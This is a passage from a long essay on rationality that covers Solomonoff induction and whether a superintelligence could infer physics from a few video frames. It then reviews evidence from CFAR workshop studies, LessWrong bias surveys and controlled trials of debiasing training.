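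At this maximum rate, twenty bits would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million. A single uncompressed frame from a modest webcam, 640 by 480 pixels with 24 bits per pixel, contains more than seven million bits. Most of these are redundant because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, but the gap between twenty bits and seven million explains why Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate a few frames of video.

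His ideal for extracting all this information is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. The reasoner discards every program whose output conflicts with the data and uses the rest to predict what comes next. If x stands for the data so far, the total weight of the surviving programs is

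M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next bit is a one is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x), once the weights have been scaled so that the chances of a one and a zero add up to 1. A program ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, so it needs ten bits of evidence to draw level.

No computer can do this. To add up the weights, it would have to know which programs eventually produce the data. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A real computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that matches, but it can never determine how much weight is still missing. A program's length also depends on the programming language. The choice of language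 stops mattering once there is enough data, but three frames may be too few.

Yudkowsky calls Solomonoff induction "only a formalism" and says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its observations efficiently.

### How well people decode unfamiliar data

In 2022, a LessWrong user tried to find out how well reasoners with limited computing power would do. *Contest An Alien Message* gave readers a file containing 2,095 numbers and two weeks to find a short program that generates it. A participant solved it in two days. The program starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, then repeatedly takes the next one or two numbers in the list, does simple arithmetic on them, and adds the results to the end.

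The file stored its numbers in a standard computer format, which gave the solvers an advantage they would not have with real aliens. A harder puzzle, *Challenge*, soon followed and used a program of about the same length. Part of its purpose was to show how hard it is for people to work out even fairly simple programs from their output. A short explanation can be very hard to find, and Solomonoff induction avoids this difficulty only by trying every program.

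People have also decoded simulated messages from space. In *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), the astronomer René Heller describes posting one of 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, a clue that the message consists of seven pictures, each 359 pixels by 757. Within a month he had received 66 correct solutions. In 2023, a European spacecraft transmitted another simulated message from Mars. Volunteers extracted it from the radio signal in ten days, but according to a European Space Agency report quoted on Slashdot, a father and daughter needed about a year to decipher it as a picture of five amino acids. These successes only weakly support Yudkowsky's claim, because people designed both messages for other people to decode, whereas nobody designed a falling apple to explain gravity.

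### Too many theories fit the apple

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued that no machine, however clever, could arrive at general relativity from the video. The apple might be falling because a large mass attracts it, but it would look the same if the ground exerted a constant force, if objects accelerated by nature, or if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. To prefer the correct explanation, the machine would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple exists somewhere out of view.

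Even a machine that guessed that masses attract each other could not find the right formula from the video. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so the force on an apple grows by about three parts in ten million as it falls one metre. Under an inverse-cube law, it would grow by nearly five parts in ten million. No webcam could detect either change, so the video is equally likely under both laws and provides zero bits of evidence for choosing between them.

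A second apple in the picture would not help. Two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which accelerates each at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared (titotal's figure is ten times too small, which does not affect the argument). In ten seconds each would move about a millionth of a millimetre, and a gentle breeze would push it billions of times harder. The evidence that distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's came from precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing near the Sun, which a video of an apple does not contain.

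titotal's readers offered several replies. A real video also contains shadows, reflections and refraction, so a machine might approach relativity through the behaviour of light. They also argued that the equations of general relativity would fit into a very short program. But a program that reproduces the video must describe the camera, the apple and the planet as well as the laws of physics. As another reader pointed out, an ideal reasoner might therefore prefer more complicated laws if they made the rest of the description simpler.

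The best reply is that titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would find general relativity fairly likely, when he wrote only that it would be considering the theory. But this defence makes the claim much less impressive, because Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory before the first frame arrives. The video can raise general relativity's share of that weight by eliminating theories that don't fit, but it raises the share of Newton's theory just as much.

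Yudkowsky's argument also relies on an analogy with the humans in the story, who would think of the right theory if they had ten years for each frame. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that those humans had grown up in a rich world, which gave them minds capable of analysing the signals. Yudkowsky had partly answered this in the story, arguing that mathematicians would have invented calculus and the geometry of projections without ever seeing a moving ball. He may be right, but those mathematicians would still have had many other things in the world to think about.

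Yudkowsky has been strict about what counts as evidence for his claim. In the LessWrong thread *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, readers discussed a computer program that had found physical laws in data. Its makers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, in a situation where they knew such quantities mattered. Yudkowsky agreed that the program did not support his claim and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

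### Standards that take the cost of thinking into account

If nobody can compute the ideal, it may be the wrong measure of human thought. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends a standard called ecological rationality, under which a way of thinking is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. For example, fielders catch a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, which brings them to the right place. They do badly if judged by how much of the available information they use, because they don't calculate the landing point from the ball's speed, angle and spin, as they could in principle.

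The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose a related standard, resource rationality. They ask which method of thinking gives the best results after subtracting the cost of the time and effort it takes. A simple example shows how this can produce anchoring. Suppose someone starts with an estimate that is 16 units too low, and each step of further thought halves the error but costs as much as an error of 1.5 units. The total cost after n steps is

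16/2ⁿ + 1.5n

This comes to 16 with no steps, 9.5 after one, 7 after two, 6.5 after three and 7 after four. The best policy is to stop after three steps, which leaves the estimate 2 units too low. An experimenter would record a bias towards the starting point, although the person could not have done better overall.

These standards are fairer to people than Solomonoff induction, and they give more useful advice because they compare methods that people can use. But the ideal is still relevant. In the example, "16 units too low" only makes sense if there is a correct answer to compare with. The best place to stop also depends on the stakes, so someone thinking about human extinction should put in much more effort to reduce the error. And a rule of thumb is ecologically rational only where it suits the environment, and people have had no chance to test theirs on a superintelligence.

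### Knowledge that requires experiments

titotal's broader point is that intelligence cannot replace measurement. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the eighteenth century with heavy balls and a delicate balance that he shielded from the wind. An experiment like this creates a situation in which different theories predict different results. titotal grants that a machine could work out the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same data, but not without the experiments. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a version of this objection in 2026.

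A physicist's column, Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), adds that a theory gains more credit for predicting a new result than for explaining a known one. General relativity accounted for an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, but physicists still wanted a new prediction, which they tested during the eclipse of 1919. This caution makes sense for people, who can adjust a theory to fit what they already know. An ideal reasoner would need it less, because it would have assigned every theory a weight before looking at the data. It would still need data that the theories predict differently. Yudkowsky concedes this in the story when he says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaotic systems also make a vast amount of information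 unpredictable, and that even a superintelligence could not recover it.

Recent AI systems can solve hard problems that people have already defined. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a test by the physicist Suvrat Raju, who collected 50 unpublished problems that would take leading physicists about a day each. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly. Finding a new theory seems to be harder. Igor Berecki's Croatian article *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that a project called Machina Mirabilis restricted an AI to what people knew in the early twentieth century, and it failed to discover relativity. That system had far more information than three frames of video contain, though its failure is weak evidence about what a much more capable machine could do.

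The objection is also weaker against a machine that can run its own experiments. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, Anthropic's model Claude controls the laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom at Yale University and collects the results, and it can do a week's worth of human work in a night. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story use experimental results as well as inference. Once they have access to the aliens' internet, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did.

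## The Center for Applied Rationality's workshops and the LessWrong surveys

The Center for Applied Rationality set out to teach the ideas in the Sequences in person, and it tried to measure the results. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists a three-day "minicamp" in May 2012. The Center soon settled on workshops of about four days, which cost $3,900 in 2013. Participants who were asked whether they were glad they had come gave an average answer of 9.3 out of 10, but people can enjoy a course without thinking better afterwards.

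The Center's fundraising appeal *Why CFAR?* (2013) lists three goals: competence, or the ability to get things done; epistemic rationality, or the ability to form accurate beliefs; and a desire to improve the world. By these standards, a workshop could do some good by helping people finish their projects, even if they stayed as biased as before. Most of the Center's measurements concerned competence and well-being.

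### What happens at a workshop

*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* describes a four-day workshop on a ranch, which the writer flew from Australia to attend. Each day had about six hours of classes, two or three hours of group activities (such as doing something participants had been putting off), and two or three hours of personal conversation in groups of three. Each class had six to ten students and one instructor. In the best classes, the instructor gave practical examples for about twenty minutes, and the students then practised in pairs with a worksheet for about forty minutes.

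One class teaches people to find cruxes. A crux is a belief that someone's position depends on, so they would change the position if they learned the belief was false. Suppose one colleague wants their company to let everyone work from home because she thinks people get more done there, and another opposes it because he thinks they get less done. If each would change sides on learning that the other was right about output, they share a crux and can check the figures. If he would still object because he likes having people around, output is not his crux, and arguing about it would waste time. Unlike replacing disputed words, this technique can help with disagreements about facts. The participant already knew the theory but found the technique much more useful with a partner who was also looking for the crux.

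Another class deals with question substitution, in which a person faces a hard question and answers an easier one without noticing. The remedy is to state both questions. One participant realised that they had been judging other people's happiness by imagining that everyone else's mind was a copy of their own. The same self-anchoring misleads people who guess at the motives of a superintelligence. Participants can notice the error more easily while filling in a worksheet about it than later without one.

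Anna Salamon, who helped found the Center, developed a technique called internal double crux, a conversation between what people believe on abstract grounds and what they actually expect to happen. Salamon (2022) explains in *Comment reply* that she got the idea partly from how mathematicians read textbooks. They may accept that a proof is sound and still not see why the theorem has to be true, so they question themselves until they do. She put many people through a ninety-minute version about the dangers of AI, which aimed for a view that the whole person could accept. Participants asked themselves whether the danger was real and whether words such as "AI" referred to anything definite.

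An older class, called "inner simulator", dealt with the same gap between what people say they expect and what they actually expect, but on a smaller scale. It used the example of whether your mother will enjoy a potted plant you are thinking of giving her.

### The randomized trial of 2012

In the summer of 2012, the Center held a lottery among some of its workshop applicants, admitting 15 and keeping 17 as controls. Both groups filled in surveys before the workshops and about a year later, and their friends filled in surveys about them. Because admission was random, applicants whose lives would have improved anyway were no more likely to be admitted than the others.

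The Center also interviewed people about intellectual topics before the workshops and rated how well they reasoned. This came closer than the surveys to measuring the quality of someone's thinking. But the ratings were unreliable and took a lot of work, so the Center did not repeat the interviews afterward.

A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly increased, but scores on two short questionnaires had improved. One measured emotional stability with two statements, about handling stress well and getting nervous easily (p = .002). The other measured general self-efficacy, people's belief that they can solve problems (p = .007). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the workshop had no effect.

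The trial was too small to say much about the outcomes that did not improve. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, a trial with two groups of n₁ and n₂ people needs an effect size of about

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With 15 and 17 people, this comes to about 1.0. Few courses of any kind raise people's happiness by a full standard deviation.

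The p-values also overstate the evidence for the two improvements, because the survey measured many outcomes and some would probably have improved by chance. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. Emotional stability passes if there were no more than 25 outcomes, and self-efficacy only if there were no more than seven. The Center said it had many more negative results, so self-efficacy probably fails. Salamon explained at the time that the staff had expected most results to be negative and wanted to find out which ideas deserved a proper test. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys, a research associate at the Center, warns that a small sample and many outcomes make false positives more likely and exaggerate the effects that reach significance.

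The Center promised to publish the details soon. When it published its next study in December 2015, a member of the control group complained that the details were still unpublished. Keys agreed that this was a mistake and explained that the staff had not thought the results very informative. But with the negative results, readers could have seen how many chances the survey had to find something positive.

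### The study of 2015

For the larger study, Keys decided against a control group because he would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Instead, he compared participants' survey answers from before and after the workshop. Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people completed a survey about a week before their workshop. Of these, 135 completed a second survey an average of 361 days after the first, with gaps ranging from 190 to 564 days. Their average age was about 27.

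The survey covered well-being, personality, behaviour and productivity. These are some of the results, with positive numbers for improvements:

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
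| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Jack, Anne and George problem | 0.19 | No |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

An effect size of 0.36 means that the average participant's satisfaction with work a year later would have ranked at about the 64th percentile of the group before the workshop. For conscientiousness, the figure is about the 59th percentile. Of the 24 measures that Keys summarises, 13 improved significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant change, so the way participants described themselves had clearly changed.

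The gains are mostly in people's judgments of themselves. Income and working hours were also self-reported, but a hopeful mood is less likely to distort them, and they did not rise. A year is a short time to raise one's income, however. Satisfaction with romantic life rose slightly because the share of participants in a relationship grew from 58% to 67%. Participants in relationships were no more satisfied than before (5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.63). A workshop might help people find partners, but some participants might have found partners over the year without it.

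Participants reported finding a new technique that worked for them about once every 98 days before the workshop and about once every 59 days afterwards. They tried new techniques more often, about once every 22 days instead of every 30, although they did not hear about them more often. The share that worked rose from 31% to 39%. If these reports are accurate, the workshop made people more willing to experiment and perhaps better at choosing what to try.

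### The tests of bias

The survey also tested four kinds of error. Because people may remember a problem they have already seen, Keys gave each problem to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This made the groups small and meant that he could not compare people's answers with their own earlier ones. Comparing people with themselves makes small changes easier to detect, because the lasting differences between people cancel out. Keys could do this for emotional stability, where he detected a change of only 0.13, while the larger change on the Jack, Anne and George problem was not significant.

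Three of the tests measured calibration, anchoring and a framing effect, in which people's preferences depend on whether they choose between two options or name a value that would make the options equal. None of the tests found a significant bias, either in the people tested before the workshop or in all the participants, so they could not show whether the workshop had reduced these biases. The participants may have been unusually unbiased to begin with, but a sample this small could also miss a weak bias. A survey of LessWrong readers with several hundred respondents did find weak anchoring.

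The remaining test was a logic problem. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that this cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Anne is married. People find the right answer only if they work through both cases.

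Before the workshop, 34% gave the right answer. In the group that saw the problem afterwards, 43% did (d = 0.19, p = .31). There were about 61 people in each group, so the improvement amounts to about five people. The smallest effect that such groups would detect 80% of the time is

d = 2.8 × √(1/61 + 1/61) ≈ 0.51

which would have required the share of correct answers to rise from 34% to about 59%. If the true effect was 0.19, the study had less than a one in five chance of finding it, and Keys would have needed about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26.

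Keys acknowledges that the study was too small to measure changes in bias. His conclusion that there was "no sign of a change" is correct, but it should not count against the workshops. The study also provides no evidence that they reduce bias, although correcting bias was the reason for founding such a centre.

### Whether the workshops caused the gains

Keys discusses four other explanations for the improvements, and his answers vary in strength.

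Participants may have given the answers that sounded best. Keys replies that this temptation was the same before and after the workshop, or perhaps stronger before, when they were describing themselves to the people about to teach them. Earlier research also supports some of his questionnaires. For example, people's scores on the happiness scale agree to some extent with their friends' reports. He concedes, however, that a workshop can change which answer people think is right. The Center taught that it is wise to plan for obstacles and to make use of one's emotions, so he puts less trust in the improvements on those two measures. Those improvements are the two largest in the table. To address this problem, the Center was also surveying two friends of each participant, but it had not finished collecting their answers when Keys published.

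People who gained nothing may have skipped the second survey. If the 31% who dropped out had not changed, the effects for the whole group would be 69% as large, or about 0.25 for satisfaction with work and 0.17 for conscientiousness. Keys thinks this is too pessimistic, and he has good evidence. He combined twelve measures that had improved into one score, on which the average gain was 0.54. The first tenth of people to reply had gained far more than the others, but among the rest, the gain depended little on when they replied. Extending that pattern to the people who never replied gives an average of 0.51. He also kept contacting nonrespondents from the last two workshops until 42 out of 48 people had answered, and their average gain was again 0.54.

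Participants might also have improved with age. Research on people in their twenties finds that happiness and emotional stability do not generally increase, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year. Participants who answered after fifteen months had gained no more than those who answered after six, so steady growth is an unlikely explanation.

Keys has the least evidence against regression to the mean. If people sign up for a workshop when they feel unusually stuck, they will probably feel better a year later whatever they do in between. He notes that many signed up months in advance and so had time to return to normal before the survey. He also asked the staff whether people tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives, on a scale from −10 to 10. The five who answered gave ratings of 3, −4, 3, −2 and 2, but these were guesses, and they disagreed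 about whether people arrived at a high or low point. The comparison between six months and fifteen months doesn't help either, because people who had been at a low point could have recovered within six months and then stayed the same, which would produce the pattern Keys found.

A comparison group would have helped even without random assignment. One reader of the study suggested surveying people who had wanted to attend but could not make the dates. Keys answered that there would have been too few of them. He had considered surveying LessWrong readers or rejected applicants, but decided against both. The study makes it likely that participants felt better about their work and habits a year later, but it does not show how much of this was due to the workshop.

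### The surveys of LessWrong readers

LessWrong's annual surveys reached far more people than the workshops did. Alexander reports in *2011 Survey Results* that 1,090 people responded, though he could confirm only that 519 of them posted on the site. In 2012, the Center added five questions about cognitive bias to the survey, choosing problems that LessWrong had not discussed in detail, and 1,101 people answered at least one.

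One question was the problem of Jack, Anne and George. Another was a choice between $55 today and $75 in 60 days. Taking the smaller sum suggests an extreme preference for the present. A third was which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, has more days on which over 60% of the babies are girls. The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more. It will have about 55 such days a year, and the larger one about 25.

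Respondents also chose between three migraine drugs. One was clearly worse than another, and its presence tends to make the better of the two look attractive for no good reason. Finally, respondents drew a random number between 0 and 999 and then estimated the height in feet of the tallest redwood tree. The strength of anchoring is the number of feet an estimate rises for each increase of one in the random number.

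The Center ranked respondents by how involved they were in the community, which it measured by their use of the site, reading of the Sequences, time in the community, standing on the site and attendance at meetings.

| Problem | Published studies | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, Anne and George: correct | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Chose $75 later | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
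| Hospitals: correct | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Chose the drug that the decoy does not favour | unknown | 44% | 57% |
| Redwood: strength of anchoring | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

On the four problems with published results, LessWrong readers did better than the original subjects. The comparison for anchoring is a little unfair, because the original study did not make it obvious that the number was arbitrary. Similar studies that did make this obvious found anchoring strengths of around 0.3. The readers still showed bias. More than half got the Jack problem wrong, and among the 578 Americans who answered the redwood question, a random number 100 feet higher raised the estimate by 14 feet.

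More involved readers did better on three of the five problems. The difference on the money question was too small to be significant, and on anchoring they did slightly worse, though this could easily be chance. On the first four problems together, people who had read nearly all of the Sequences gave the less biased answer 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had never heard of them. Higher intelligence does not seem to explain the difference. When the Center controlled for self-reported scores on IQ tests and university entrance exams, the gap on the Jack problem shrank only from 27 percentage points to 24.

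These results would look much the same whether the Sequences improved their readers' reasoning or attracted people who already reasoned well. Someone who enjoys logic puzzles is more likely to read hundreds of essays about reasoning and also more likely to think carefully about Jack and Anne, and test scores do not measure that enjoyment. Even the least involved third did more than twice as well on that problem as the students in the published study, which is easier to explain by who visits the site than by what they learned there. The survey also had no time limit, so committed members may have put more effort into it. Readers who have learned what such problems look like may also recognise a trick question without being any less biased in ordinary life.

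The survey results are also uncertain because respondents chose whether to take part. According to *2012 Survey Results*, about half of the respondents read the site without contributing to it, while some people very close to the community did not know about the survey.

In the 2013 survey, people who had attended one of the Center's workshops said they found a useful technique every 81 days, compared with every 154 days for other respondents. They also believed more strongly that people can change, which psychologists call a growth mindset (d = 0.21). But when Keys followed people through a workshop in the 2015 study, their growth mindset did not change significantly. It was already high beforehand, at 3.04 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.86 among the former participants in the 2013 survey. He takes this as some evidence that people with a growth mindset are more likely to sign up.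 A one-time survey can make that difference in who signs up look like an effect of the workshop. The same problem may affect the survey findings about the Sequences and bias.

### Salamon's account of what went wrong

By 2022 Salamon had concluded that the Center had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as the dangers of AI. She calls her explanation personal guesswork, and she did not consult most of her former colleagues. Her account is still valuable because she saw the Center from the inside and much of her criticism is of herself.

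Her main explanation is that the staff rarely found out whether their techniques worked. They kept a class if the instructors found it convincing and the students liked it and seemed changed by it. They paid too little attention to whether it helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world. Checking this is slow and often disappointing, whereas a class that impresses people brings immediate rewards. As a result, instructors who skipped the checks drew more attention than those who made them.

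The surveys could not provide this guidance, because too few people attended any one workshop for its results to be distinguished from chance. In 2013, a commenter on *Why CFAR?* had proposed a better test, using randomized trials to measure what happens in people's lives or how accurately they predict events. Others on the same page objected that the staff had few achievements outside teaching. Salamon partly accepts their point. She recalls Yudkowsky's advice that teachers of rationality should also do some other difficult job well, and regrets that the Center's courses had so little connection to such work.

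Salamon had hoped that concern about AI would provide the missing discipline, since people who believe human survival is at stake have strong reason to want techniques that work. But nobody could tell within a few months or years whether a technique had made AI safer, while it was immediately clear whether it had persuaded a participant to take the danger seriously. She tried to teach people to think without telling them what to conclude, but she now believes she came to favour the techniques that led them to her own conclusion.

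Internal double crux is her main example. She featured it prominently in workshops for computer scientists, largely because it often persuaded people to worry about AI. In hindsight, she thinks it often helped people talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe, by letting their verbal reasoning override doubts they could not put into words. She describes a man who had burnt out working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He returned to the work and burnt out badly about a year later.

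She also admits to managing appearances at workshops that the Center ran from 2018 to 2020, partly to help the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, often withheld opinions that conflicted with the institute's and were probably wrong, and chose some of the classes to make the staff look competent. This is common in recruitment, but it discourages the open discussion of mistakes that a rationality workshop is supposed to teach.

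The Center's measure of success had a similar weakness. In May 2016 it began surveying former participants to count those whose expected impact on the world had increased because of the Center. The staff judged from each person's answers whether their current path was valuable, whether it was much better than the previous one, and whether the Center had played a significant part in the change. They counted 18% of those surveyed. People might choose better careers because they have learned to think more clearly, or they might adopt their teachers' priorities because they like and admire them, and this measure cannot distinguish between the two.

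Salamon believes the workshops helped many people, both directly and by introducing them to one another. She also believes some programmes for researchers produced useful techniques because the research itself showed what helped. Her account explains how a group that knew about confirmation bias could still build a course around reactions that confirmed its hopes. It is hard to know whether her explanation is right, since she offers stories and no comparison with a group that did things differently.

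### The workshops since 2025

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) stopped its regular workshops for several years. It describes experimental workshops in Prague in 2022 and a short one at a summer camp, and it resumed full workshops in Austin and San Francisco in 2025. In 2022, Salamon wrote that she wanted participants to keep their attention on the outside world and spend less effort on reshaping their own minds. One new activity that fits this aim is Questing, in which participants work in pairs and take fifteen-minute turns, one trying to get something done while the other watches.

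In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant estimates that talking to instructors during Questing saved at least 20 hours of research work. The participant adds that this was closer to professional advice than to training in rationality, and that given the long flights, the trip may not have been worth it overall. One instructor told the group that there was little hope of teaching anybody a full set of nineteen skills, but more hope of finding people who had seventeen and teaching them the last two, which would differ from person to person. If the workshops help in this way, the average score on any one test of bias will barely change even when most participants benefit, and the claim that the workshops help will be harder to check.

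Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the new workshops, and the participant relied on the 2015 study when deciding to go. The participant compared its effect of 0.36 on job satisfaction to the effect of antidepressants, which is about 0.3. A commenter pointed out that the two numbers measure different things. The antidepressant figure is the difference between people who took the drug and people who took a placebo, many of whom also get better, while the workshop figure is the whole change over a year. The participant agreed and suggested comparing people who attend a workshop with those who attend an ordinary gathering of the same community, to help separate the effect of the classes from that of a few enjoyable days in like-minded company.

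## Controlled trials of training against bias

The studies of the Center's workshops did not establish whether training makes people less biased. Psychologists outside the rationalist community have tested this more directly, and the US government paid for much of the work. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, picked six biases that it believed affect every kind of intelligence analysis and sponsored computer games meant to reduce them.

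### An hour of play

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tested two of these games in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), comparing each with a video on the same three biases. The first game covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's actions by their character and ignoring their circumstances). The second covered anchoring, representativeness (judging probability by resemblance) and social projection (assuming others think and feel as you do).

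In the first game, *Missing*, the player is an amateur detective searching for a neighbour who is caught up in a fraud at the drug company where she works. The player makes decisions that tend to bring out the biases, including eight that bring out confirmation bias. After each of three levels, the game stops for a review in which experts define the biases and describe professionals who showed them, such as the analysts who concluded before the Iraq War that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The player then learns how biased their decisions were and how they could have avoided the errors, and works through practice problems with immediate feedback.

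In one lesson, someone bakes a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients. It turns out well, and the player has to find out whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches the player to replace the honey with sugar and keep the margarine and brown flour, rather than bake another cake with honey, as they may be tempted to do. If the cake with sugar is just as good, the honey was not the reason.

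The game took about an hour. The video took about half an hour and gave definitions, examples and advice, but no practice or feedback. Participants took bias tests before the training, immediately after it, and again eight weeks later for the first set of biases or twelve weeks later for the second. Immediately after the training, the games had reduced bias by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. At the last test, the reductions were at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos, so most of the improvement had lasted. Participants also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not taught.

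Everyone in these experiments either played a game or watched a video about bias, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the tests repeatedly. A later evaluation by Rhodes and colleagues checked this by showing some people an unrelated video. They also became less biased over eight weeks, but by less than people who played the games. The results for anchoring are unusable because the questions meant to measure it gave inconsistent results. For the other biases, the evidence that the effects of the training lasted is fairly good, although people who have taken a course on bias can guess the purpose of a questionnaire full of reasoning problems.

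### A racing team on a cold day

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the training worked when nobody was expecting a test. Graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, played the game *Missing* and also solved a business case in one of their ordinary courses. Some happened to play the game before the case and others after it. The syllabus did not mention the case, different teachers ran the two activities, and nobody told the students that they were connected.

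In the case, the student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large and certain cost, while racing looks profitable unless the engine fails. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the engine, like the shuttle, is dangerous in the cold. One graph plots the temperatures at which engines have failed, and another, on a different scale, plots the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold.

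Suppose that engines failed in all three cold races and in three of eighteen warm ones. A graph of only the failures would show three in cold weather and three in warm, which suggests that temperature does not matter. A student who wants to race and finds nothing alarming in that graph may never look for the fifteen warm races without failures.

The researchers left out 26 students who might have known the case, which left 290. Of the 108 who had not yet trained, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. If the training caused the whole difference, it changed the decisions of about 13 students in 100, while 59 still made the wrong choice.

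Sellier and colleagues say trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, but their figures show a relative fall of about 19% (13.4 percentage points from 72.2%). With groups of this size, the data are consistent with a true fall of anywhere between about 2 and 24 points.

The students had trained an average of 18 days before the case. Among those who trained up to 11 days before it, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of those who trained 43 to 52 days before it. This difference could easily be chance, so there is no clear sign that the effect faded. But the second group had only 57 students, and its result does not differ reliably from that of the untrained students either, so the study is better evidence for an effect after a week or two than after six weeks.

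### Students who chose their own dates

Sellier and colleagues did not randomly assign students to training dates. The students picked their sessions from a list, and those who signed up early may have been keener or more careful than the rest. But they could not have chosen a date in order to do better on the case, because they did not know about it.

To check for such a difference, the researchers controlled for grades, work experience, English, sex, scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and, where they had the results, scores on a business school entrance exam. The effect remained after these controls. Trained students scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but they took it after the game, which may have encouraged them to think more carefully.

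They also compared students who trained just before the case with students who trained just after it. Students who chose dates a day or two apart are less likely to differ in eagerness than students who chose dates weeks apart. If eagerness explained the result, the gap between the two groups should have shrunk as the dates got closer together, but it grew.

| Students included | Number | Untrained who raced | Trained who raced |
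|---|---|---|---|
| All | 290 | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Trained within 3 days of the case | 94 | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| Trained within 2 days | 75 | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| Trained within 1 day | 50 | 85.7% | 50.0% |

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But the smaller groups are part of the larger ones, so the four rows are not independent confirmations. The students also came from three degree programmes, each of which used the case in its own course, and the researchers did not list programme among their controls. They had not published an analysis plan in advance. Assigning training dates at random would have addressed most of these doubts, including any about unmeasured differences.

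It is also unclear what the students learned. In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average compared with 2.07), but hardly any more arguments against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). They paid no more attention to temperature, which was the key to the case. The game teaches people to look for evidence against their theory, but these explanations do not show that trained students found more of it.

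The training may simply have made students more cautious, and the cautious choice was the right one in this case. Sellier and colleagues considered this explanation and controlled for confidence, which was lower in trained students. The effect of training remained but was only just significant. But a person can be confident and still avoid risks. Testing students on a second case, in which the evidence favours the risky choice, would settle the matter, because those who had learned to weigh evidence would take the risk. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* acknowledges that the result comes from a single field experiment and needs replication.

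### Three hours of training, four weeks later

A Hungarian experiment gives less reason for optimism. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, randomly assigned 154 university students to two training groups and an untrained control group. The three-hour sessions covered ten biases, including the sunk cost fallacy, overconfidence and the neglect of base rates (the mistake people made about the engineers and lawyers).

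For some of the biases, students only heard an explanation, an example from life and advice on how to avoid the error. For the others, they first read several stories that shared little except the bias, and worked out in small groups what connected them. They then recalled or imagined occasions when they might make the mistake and discussed how they would use the remedy. The two training groups received opposite combinations, so for each bias, one group got the explanation and the other got the fuller method.

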